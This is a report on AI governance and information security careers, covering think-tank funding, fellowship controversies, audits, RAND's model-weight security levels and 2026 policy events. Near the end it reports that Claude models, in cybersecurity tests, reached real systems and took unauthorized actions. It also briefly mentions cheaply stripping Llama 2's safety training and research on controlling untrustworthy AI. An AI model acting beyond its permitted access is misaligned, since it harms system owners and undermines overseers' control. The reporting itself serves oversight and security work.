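The Centre for the Governance of AI opened in 2018, with Dafoe as founding director and Flynn as founding assistant director. The field was small, and some early entrants rose very fast. By the end of 2021, the centre had left Oxford University and its acting director was Ben Garfinkel, who had finished his bachelor's degree five years before. Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind, where, according to 80,000 Hours, he directs work on frontier safety and governance.

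A much larger employer in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank on new technologies and national security. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch it. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on February 28 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence community's research agency.

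That November, the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million over two years for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. Shortly before its third year, CSET announced that its main funder had raised the total to more than $100 million. The center also hired Flynn as a research fellow, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

In December 2021, 80,000 Hours still estimated that only a handful of people worked on AI policy with a long-term view. That may have been true in a narrow sense, because CSET studied many effects of technology on security and did not hire people only to work on catastrophic risks. But an official looking for advice on AI had many more experts to call than in 2017.

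Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in existing offices through its Technology Policy Fellowship, which opened to applicants in 2021. Recent graduates could go to think tanks, initially for six months, and people with several years of experience could go to federal agencies, Congress or think tanks. The first class included 15 fellows in AI or biosecurity policy, who started their placements in the summer of 2022. Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940, or about $190,000 per fellow, including grants to some host organizations and the cost of running the program.

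The same year, a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, started a similar fellowship with an initial $3 million from Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours soon listed the fellowship among the best ways into government.

### Why policy fell to second place in 2022

In March 2022, 80,000 Hours moved policy below technical safety research because demand for engineers was growing. These programs were just getting started, and Open Philanthropy's first fellows had not yet begun work, so the change is not evidence that 80,000 Hours' staff thought less of policy than before.

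The policy field still had a serious weakness that 80,000 Hours didn't cite. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, had spent hundreds of hours discussing with experienced colleagues which goals to pursue. In 2021 he reported that they agreed on very little, not even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. This made it hard to spend money well, because he couldn't hire experts to work toward a goal when nobody was sure that reaching it would help.

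The research had made some progress. Muehlhauser considered CSET's studies of the computer chip supply chain among the most informative work since 2015, and they led to specific policy options. But the field as a whole remained hard to survey. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, still found a lack of clarity about the field's different research programs.

An engineer who joined a safety team in 2022 could start running experiments within weeks, while someone who joined a federal agency might wait many years for an important decision about AI. Muehlhauser guessed that the period with the most important decisions would begin between 2025 and 2060. A ranking based on current shortages favors the engineer, but Dafoe's argument favors the official if the decisions come later in that range, because someone who entered government in 2022 would by then have experience that nobody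 can gain quickly. Policy regained first place in August 2024.

### The risk of doing harm

Advisers had always warned that people in this path could make things worse. Brundage gave the example of someone who makes an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that AI will give a country an advantage over its rivals while saying too little about cooperation. Sensational claims or poor analysis could also discredit the field.

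When Wiblin asked how seriously newcomers should take this, Brundage called the concern reasonable but said that failing to act has risks too. He advised people to learn the range of expert views and to stay modest about subjects they don't know well. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists a higher chance of accidental harm than in most other governance work as one of the path's drawbacks.

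### Who pays the fellows

In 2023, press reports criticized the fellowships on different grounds. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and he objected to fellows drafting legislation. Open Philanthropy had listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among a fellow's tasks when it described its own earlier program.

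The defense was that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing Horizon's fellows. This addresses the suspicion that the funder picked people for particular offices. But a fellowship that selects people who already share its funder's views can influence policy without instructions from the funder. Open Philanthropy staff said in their *AMA* about the earlier program that they were especially keen on fellows who shared their focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity.

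TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also place outside experts in congressional offices as fellows, a practice Open Philanthropy did not invent, and many of those offices want the help. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff in AI policy, describes congressional aides who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. If Congress excluded the fellows without hiring its own experts, its members would have to rely more on lobbyists.

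The criticism later extended to CSET. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Georgetown kept paying the salary of Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's cybersecurity project, while he worked in the Biden White House. The federal government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donors didn't pay for his government work.

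The Washington Examiner also raised a conflict of interest, which is harder to dismiss. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, so a donor with a financial stake in an AI company was paying for much of Washington's expert advice on AI. This doesn't show that he influenced the advice or that it was wrong, but it gave opponents a reason to distrust it.

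In the July 2023 version of its article on US policy careers, 80,000 Hours warned that one person's bad conduct in government could hurt others from the same small community, such as effective altruists, who wanted to work there. Stretton's objection was about who paid the fellows, so it applied however well they behaved.

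## AI governance since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after 80,000 Hours had moved AI policy down to second place. Public attention to AI rose quickly, and governments began to act. In July 2023 the Biden administration started collecting voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and in October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, and South Korea hosted another in May 2024. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks.

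In a 2023 review, 80,000 Hours described six kinds of AI governance work: government, research, company policy, advocacy, auditing and international coordination. It knew of few openings in advocacy, because there was not yet a large public movement to regulate AI. It also knew of few in auditing, where its main example was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities in early 2023. Both companies had volunteered for the tests. By August 2024, 80,000 Hours saw a "particularly large increase" in open governance roles, though it gave no count.

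The American part of this progress was fragile. Biden's order applied mainly to the government, not to private companies, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (July 2024) reported that federal agencies had finished every task due within 270 days on schedule, and that Apple had joined 15 other companies in the voluntary commitments. Six months later, President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The government's new institute for testing AI models survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

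Federal policy kept shifting. According to 80,000 Hours, Congress considered banning certain state AI laws for ten years in June 2025, and that December Trump signed an order meant to weaken such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. In June 2026 he signed an order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Knowing how to test a model was useful throughout, while someone who had trained to carry out one particular order could have lost the job before starting it.

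### Why governance returned to first place

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for ranking governance above technical safety research. Some were observations about the field, and others were judgments about what the world will need.

| Reason given | Kind | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Open roles had increased sharply, and governments were readier to act | Evidence | Job openings, new laws and orders |
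| People with strong technical records were choosing governance | Evidence | Cases known to the staff |
| Companies were resisting policies meant to reduce risk | Evidence | Visible lobbying |
| Many experts were increasingly excited about technical governance | Evidence of opinion | Conversations in the field |
| Governance was less developed than technical research | Mostly judgment | A comparison of the two fields |
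| Governance staff inside AI organizations can affect how the technology develops | Judgment | A view of how companies make decisions |
| Risks other than misalignment might be most of the danger | Judgment | An estimate it called highly uncertain |
| Strategic decisions might be needed to buy time for safety research | Judgment | A forecast about competition |
| Rules would be needed to make companies use technical solutions consistently | Judgment | A forecast about company behavior |

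Even the observations don't establish how the paths should rank. More vacancies make a new applicant more valuable only if employers would otherwise struggle to fill them. Skilled people moving into a field suggests that the work is worthwhile, but it also leaves less for the next person to do. The experts may have been excited for reasons already in the table, in which case their enthusiasm adds little further evidence.

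Industry opposition could also mean either that safety advocates are badly needed or that they will lose. In the week of the new ranking, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, over the opposition of much of the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that gave the advocates part of what they wanted. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe.

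Risks other than misalignment could by themselves decide whether technical research or governance work ranks higher. The ones 80,000 Hours had in mind were catastrophic misuse, such as an AI-designed pathogen, lasting dictatorship, and the possible suffering of digital minds. In an example with invented figures, a year of technical research removes 2 millionths of the risk from misalignment only, while a year of governance work removes 1 millionth of every risk. Research then removes 1.4 millionths of the total risk if misalignment makes up 70% of it, but only 0.8 millionths if misalignment makes up 40%. Governance removes 1 millionth in both cases, so the order reverses at 50%. Real technical research also helps against misuse, so the true crossover is lower, but nobody knows misalignment's share well enough to say whether it is above or below that point.

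The last two reasons in the table depend on technical research succeeding. Extra time is useful mainly if researchers use it well, and a rule that makes every company adopt a safe training method can work only if someone has invented one. Technical research and governance work make each other more valuable, and the better choice for one more person depends on which field is further behind. 80,000 Hours thought governance was further behind, but it didn't publish the number of people or jobs in each field.

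It still ranked governance first in September 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The evidence that the federal government was ready to act was weaker by then than when the ranking changed, so the ranking presumably rested more on the judgments, which an election doesn't change.

### What evaluators, auditors and technical advisers do

Technical governance, now labeled a "Key bottleneck", covers several kinds of work. Suppose a law bars a company from releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, unless the company has effective safeguards. People have to measure what the model can do, check what the company did, and help officials write the law so that it works.

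Whether a model can "help an amateur" is too vague to test, so an evaluator breaks the question into tasks whose answers experts can score, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The evaluator gives the model suitable tools, runs each task many times and compares the results with what amateurs manage using only a search engine. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester gave it bad instructions and someone who stole the model could do better with more effort. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time trying to improve a model's performance before they conclude that it can't do something.

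An auditor checks whether a company is following the law or its own promises. This can include testing the model, and 80,000 Hours also lists auditing the company's computing use and security practices. The auditor might ask which versions of a model the company tested before its own staff began using them, and what managers did when a test went badly.

The number of auditors affects what they find. If a company puts 500 versions of its models into internal use and skips the required test for 10 of them, an auditor who examines 50 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. Examining 150 raises the chance to about 97% but takes three times as much work. Neither figure applies if the company chooses which records the auditor sees, so an auditor's powers matter as much as the size of the team.

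A technical adviser explains technical details to people who make decisions. A legislator who doesn't know that removing a model's safeguards costs far less than training it might write a rule that covers only the original developer. Even a rule that everyone supports can fail because of its details. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia made a chip for China that fell just below the limit. The adviser has to notice such gaps while officials can still change the wording.

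### Skill, scarcity and pay

The technical skill these jobs need varies widely, and research needs the most. For most of the other jobs, 80,000 Hours wants people who are comfortable with numbers, can program, and can follow a machine learning paper, but they don't need to know how to train a frontier model. It reports that people in Washington often value credentials that their holders consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science. One widely read analysis of a specific question can make its writer a recognized expert, even without a long résumé.

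Employers find few people who have technical knowledge and can explain it to a senator's aide. Technical people can usually earn much more at an AI company than in policy, and many never consider policy because they assume it requires a political background. Experts told 80,000 Hours that the ability to act as a "bridge" between technical people and policymakers is one of the most useful skills in this career.

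Independent auditing is especially short of people. Many safety-minded lawmakers and researchers now want "independent verification organizations", which would monitor companies from outside industry and government. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there aren't enough people with the right skills to staff a strong system, and that training them may take longer than many realize. A Massachusetts proposal would give these organizations access to models before release and let them question the companies. This work requires experienced people who know where a company might hide or overlook a problem.

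The need for trust further shrinks the pool of auditors, because even excellent work may not reassure people if many in Washington distrust the auditor. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies they would audit, and some still own shares in them. Others come from nonprofits with views of their own. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement.

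Pay is good by the standards of nonprofits and government. The table shows four jobs from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board: a *Technical Governance Researcher*, a *Computer Scientist, AI Test and Evaluation*, a *Head of US Policy* and a *US/National Security Specialist*.

| Job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Technical governance researcher | $120,000–200,000 |
| Computer scientist testing AI for national security, Fort Belvoir, Virginia | $121,785–158,322 |
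| Head of US policy at GovAI, Washington | $170,000–205,000 |
| US/national security specialist at Apollo Research, Washington | $150,000–240,000, plus equity |

Apollo wanted at least six years of experience, half of it in US intelligence or defense, and an existing security clearance, so its pay doesn't show what beginners can expect. The engineering job in Berkeley on the same board that summer paid up to $600,000. 80,000 Hours reports that policy organizations and governments pay much less than frontier companies and that the gap widens with seniority. The four advertisements fit that pattern, though they are a small sample.

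Job security is also worse than in industry. Some posts depend on government budgets or short contracts, and others end when a politician leaves office. Much of the demand for auditors depends on laws that haven't passed yet.

### From one path to several

In 2025, 80,000 Hours had a single governance path, which covered jobs as different as engineering at METR and answering voters' letters as a congressional aide. It had split the path up by June 2026, and in November it added a career review of national security. The new guides are more useful for judging fit because these jobs have different drawbacks.

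The main drawback of policy research is that a career's work may make no difference. In 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, several experts warn that much of the research may prove useless. Results arrive slowly, and even when a government adopts a policy, it is hard to know whether a particular paper mattered or whether the policy did any good. As an encouraging example, the review cites CSET, whose researchers began studying export controls and AI security in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and later testified before Congress on controls. The review also suggests a low-commitment test for beginners, in which they publish some analysis, ask for comments, and stop working alone after a month or so if the response is poor.

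People can enter the executive branch as political appointees or civil servants. Appointees shape strategy but nearly always have to belong to the president's party, and they leave with the administration. Civil servants stay and implement policies, and 80,000 Hours considers implementation a more common bottleneck than a lack of ideas. But it generally advises against a junior civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post takes so long. This is a change from the 2019 case for working in Washington, which relied partly on an ordinary federal employee's odds of reaching the top of the service.

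People advance faster in Congress. An able intern can reach an influential policy job in two or three years, and most positions require few formal credentials. The drawbacks are low starting pay, weeks of more than 60 hours and, nearly always, a lasting tie to one party. All else equal, 80,000 Hours prefers Senate offices to House offices, committees to the offices of individual members, and the majority to the minority. Committees do most of the detailed work on bills. Those that set budgets have more influence on AI than people often realize, because they fund the agencies that would test it.

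National security work offers access to some of the most consequential decisions about AI, but 80,000 Hours says in its November summary that people who do it should be comfortable working with the military and serving American interests specifically. They may have no colleagues whose main motive is AI safety. Most government jobs in this area require citizenship, and many require a security clearance, which can take months to get. Many of the jobs need less technical skill than outsiders expect and more skill at briefing busy people. 80,000 Hours has recommended few jobs in the Defense Department because it sees a large potential for harm there.

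### The accord and the midterm elections

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On December 3 they agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and a committee of independent board members is supposed to review each company's compliance.

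The accord creates demand for auditors almost immediately, but nobody can train one in four weeks. The first auditors will have to come from existing evaluation groups, accounting and security firms, or the companies themselves, and some will leave useful jobs. The accord could create as few as 18 posts if the companies hire general audit firms that put three AI specialists on each of the six audits, or 72 if each audit needs 12. These numbers are invented, but the range is realistic because the published terms don't specify how deep an audit must go.

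Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in strict accreditation, but her question is good because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a demanding one.

Binding rules would create steadier work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) found that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Anyone who begins training now takes the risk that none of these proposals becomes law.

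Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027, for a term that 80,000 Hours thinks may cover "the two most important years in AI’s development". Before the election, 80,000 Hours had cited a poll in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In its analysis of the results, Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

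The change immediately affects job seekers on Capitol Hill. Democratic aides, rather than Republican ones, will work for the people who chair committees, call hearings and issue subpoenas. Republicans still have a better chance of being appointed to the executive branch because Trump remains president. He can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. AI laws will therefore need his consent or many Republican votes, which makes people whom both parties trust more valuable than the election results alone suggest. Single-subject bills rarely pass on their own, so much of the work will be getting provisions into the annual budget and defense bills.

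### Objections to governance careers

The oldest objection is that influence comes too late. In his job table on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that government and think tank work suits generalists but probably takes a long time to have an impact. In a 2023 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein argued that AI experts who want to affect policy must move to Washington and spend years building relationships there. A newcomer may not have enough time to do that if AI systems take over AI research before 2030, which many people at the leading companies consider possible.

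80,000 Hours says in its guide to Washington that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy more often than they underestimate it. For anyone who expects the key decisions within three to five years, it recommends fellowships, congressional jobs and short master's degrees, and advises against most doctorates, which can take six years or more. For people who can move to Washington soon, this answers the objection that becoming useful takes too long. It is less help to a first-year student, or to a foreigner who can't get a clearance.

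Party ties can also restrict a career. Even a donation to a candidate can associate someone with one party and shut them out of many jobs while the other party governs. Civil servants and staff of nonpartisan think tanks avoid much of this, and political appointees often work at a think tank or a contractor such as RAND while the other party is in power. State governments are another option, since they act faster than Congress and their jobs are easier to get. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. But Congress can override state laws, as it considered doing in 2025.

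A more basic objection is that governments may adopt bad policies, and that more talented people in government could help them do it sooner. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, says in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025) that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons are a real threat. But he thinks it is too early to regulate AI, because a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

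The American response to opioids supports part of Ball's case. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was becoming the larger cause of death, and deaths kept rising through 2022. 80,000 Hours uses this example to argue for more capable people in government, who might notice that a threat has changed. Ball could use it to argue for waiting until the threat is clear. Waiting is riskier with AI if the first clear evidence is itself a catastrophe, so his view is more persuasive for harms that a country can survive and learn from.

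Audits can do harm by persuading people that a risk is under control when it isn't. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A model could pass every existing test and still be dangerous. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing what they didn't test and what the company wouldn't show them, but companies that pay for audits may resist this. 80,000 Hours advises people in government to avoid actions with a large possible downside and to gain experience before taking on powerful roles. This is sensible for individuals, but it slows down the people the field wants to promote quickly.

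There may already be enough junior policy researchers. Policy research has no "Key bottleneck" label, which is weak evidence that plenty of people already want to write policy papers. 80,000 Hours says the wider field is still small and new institutions keep appearing, but those institutions first need people who can run them. A beginner rejected by several think tanks may do better in a state legislature, where staffs are small, few people know much about AI, and one capable hire can make an unusual difference.

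## Information security

People in information security try to stop thieves from copying AI models. AI laws bind the companies that train the models but do little to restrain such thieves. 80,000 Hours hadn't studied this career closely in 2020, but by April 2024 it ranked information security fourth on its list.

The case for it grew out of a failed search. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the groups it funded. It still hadn't found one in 2019, when two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks.)

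Zabel and Muehlhauser expected governments and other well-funded attackers to try to steal from the leading AI projects. A theft could put the most advanced system in the hands of someone malicious or careless. It could also intensify a race between developers and leave less time for safety work. Information security matters in biology too, because researchers who look for gaps in a country's defenses against disease have to write them down, and their notes would help anyone planning a biological attack.

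Good security experts could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and often put them in charge of large teams. The job at Open Philanthropy carried less prestige and didn't match any standard title. The organization's staff knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and they were wary of showing a stranger the weaknesses in grantees' systems.

Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people who already worried about catastrophic risks should learn security themselves. They estimated demand at about 3 to 15 such people at the time, and thought it would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, with more than 75 plausible. They recommended training in a strong team at Google or another large technology company, or at an intelligence agency such as the American NSA or the British GCHQ. They advised people to switch only if they could accept going a couple of years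 without finding a directly relevant job.

Their evidence came mainly from one employer, and part of the difficulty was specific to funders. Grantees might feel unable to turn away an expert sent by the organization that paid them, so Open Philanthropy had to choose more carefully than most. But the forecast soon looked cautious. Jeffrey Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022, including him. By February 2024 it had a few dozen members. If those jobs count as work on catastrophic risk, one company had roughly matched the ten-year forecast of 25 in half the time.

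### How security reached the list

80,000 Hours relayed Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument in 2020, along with a dissent from Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert. Schneier had said on the group's podcast that security would become increasingly crucial, but he doubted that it was especially important for AI and biological risks.

Jarrah Bloomfield wrote a detailed career review of information security for 80,000 Hours in 2023. It opens with the 2016 US presidential election, when John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received a fake warning about his email password. A campaign aide who checked it meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Russian intelligence hackers got into the account and leaked its contents shortly before the election. Nobody knows whether the leak changed the result, but the story shows how much can depend on a routine security decision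 at an important organization.

80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* justifies the addition by reporting that people at AI companies often told its staff that security jobs were very important but difficult to fill, and that many employers wanted candidates who cared about preventing catastrophe. The path also had a good fallback, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. That growth makes the path less risky for someone who trains for it and never finds a job in AI. However, the forecast isn't evidence that security reduces AI risk, and strong demand elsewhere makes hiring harder for nonprofits.

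Bloomfield also said the career can disappoint because many organizations have security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and business customers. It is not uncommon for those staff to realize that they are barely making anything safer. He advised beginners to spend their first few years somewhere with good security and experienced colleagues, even if its mission matters less. A small nonprofit may have only one security specialist, so a beginner there would have nobody to learn from.

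### What a thief could do with a model

A model's weights contain the results of most of the work that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million. Producing about 750 words with a trained model cost less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

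The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A company can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close a customer's account, but only when the model runs on the company's own computers. The thief can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests by training it again. Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released publicly.

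A company might obey a law against releasing a dangerous model without effective filters by delaying the release. If a criminal group copies the weights in the meantime, it can still run the model without filters. No one can reliably recall the weights once copies have spread. RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Theft would also undermine plans to handle dangerous systems carefully. Many rely on the developer to go slowly and limit what the system may do. Ladish argued that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to follow its developer's precautions, especially if they stole it because they felt behind in a race.

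Anthropic's policy proposal *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) classifies the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, as it does some kinds of serious harm. Reporting a theft would help officials respond but would not recover the weights.

Like model weights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines these insights, some of which are simple enough for an employee to pass on in a short conversation. A rival who learns one still has to pay for training, so it gains less immediately than from stolen weights, but this kind of theft is much harder to prevent.

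### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method doesn't stop the others, so RAND defined five levels of overall security, each based on the attackers it should stop.

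| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Strict limits on access to weights, software that makes copying difficult |
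| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use, supervised access for everyone |

The hardware limits at SL4 work because weights are very large and a model's answers are small. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under six hours. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought companies could set such limits without disrupting their business, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and would seriously interfere with legitimate use.

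RAND also calls for more independent layers of defense at each higher level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, for example, the chance of getting through two is 25%, but the chance of getting through eight is about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, which they aren't if one employee has the authority to switch off several of them.

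The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. People who enter the field to protect AI from the strongest attackers may therefore be working on a problem with no complete solution. Lower levels are still useful because they reduce the number of groups that could succeed.

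### Where the companies stand

RAND didn't grade individual companies. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they needed SL5 and that reaching it might take five years of research and about a third of a company's AI budget. But he said the problem, unlike alignment, didn't require new fundamental science.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 by mid-2026. Anthropic had begun adopting some stricter measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. If this assessment and the earlier one are both right, the companies improved by perhaps half a level in more than two years, while the theft of their models became far more dangerous. But both are outsiders' estimates, and companies keep many details secret to avoid helping attackers.

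Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 show that security can fail in ordinary ways. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what appears to be the same breach, in which a few workers at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any model weights.

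*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* now recommends SL4 for the industry. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of July 1, 2027 for completing most of a long list of security improvements. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into guarding its buildings.

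A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements for data centers, though paying to meet them is much harder than writing them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 was appropriate for the models of its time and that only SL5 would give real assurance. But it argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because of pressure from less careful competitors.

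### From information security to AI security

In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos because the model had found security flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". The company first gave a small group of partners access so they could fix important software. Eight weeks later it released a public version, Fable. Within days the US government, citing national security, made the company switch Fable off.

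80,000 Hours' *AI security*, which replaced the older career review, opens with these events. It acknowledges that people dispute how dangerous Fable was and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. The new review is broader than the old one. It covers protecting AI from outsiders, protecting other systems from AI, and checking that companies and governments obey rules about AI. That last task could make a treaty possible, because countries are unlikely to stop racing if they can't tell whether their rivals have stopped. Some of this work requires security features in the chips.

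The second task became more urgent in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on July 30, in which Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, but a misconfiguration in an outside party's test environment gave the models internet access. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported a case from its own tests. It had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

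Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered four cases and judged the models' behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The cases show that a capable model can cause a breach while trying to finish an assigned task. The report found no attempt at concealment, so they don't show that the models were secretly planning to escape.

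OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company slowed its work that summer because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The procedure needs people who can investigate a possible intrusion quickly, which is a standard job in security.

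80,000 Hours now says the path suits people with security experience much better than people who know only AI. It thinks most security professionals can learn enough about AI on the job or in their own time, while the habit of looking for ways a system could fail takes years of practice. Many leaders in AI safety have little security experience. Early researchers on controlling untrustworthy AI, for example, overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, an established way to isolate software that might be harmful.

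This almost reverses the advice of 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who already cared about catastrophic risks to learn security. The main reason for the change is that few employers can now wait for an AI specialist to train in security. 80,000 Hours gives no figures on how long either transition takes, so its claim is an expert judgment. But the summer's incidents fit it, because an experienced security engineer knows to look for faults like an unintended internet connection in a test environment, even without understanding how the model works.

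Pay is less of an obstacle than it was for Open Philanthropy in 2018. According to 80,000 Hours, even nonprofits and small companies can now offer salaries comparable to those of other security jobs. Governments pay less, and frontier companies pay a lot.

### What is neglected and what is well funded

"AI security" is too broad a term to show where help is scarce. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving compares the main kinds of work. The post gives her own views, and she describes the research behind it as relatively shallow.

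Chaver shortlisted five problems that she wants more people to work on: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who may use dangerous abilities, verifying how others use computing power, making it safe to use AI systems that might be untrustworthy, and detecting and stopping AI systems that operate without permission. She estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to these problems as they relate to existential risk. Many worked on them only part-time, so their combined work equaled that of 40 to 60 full-time staff.

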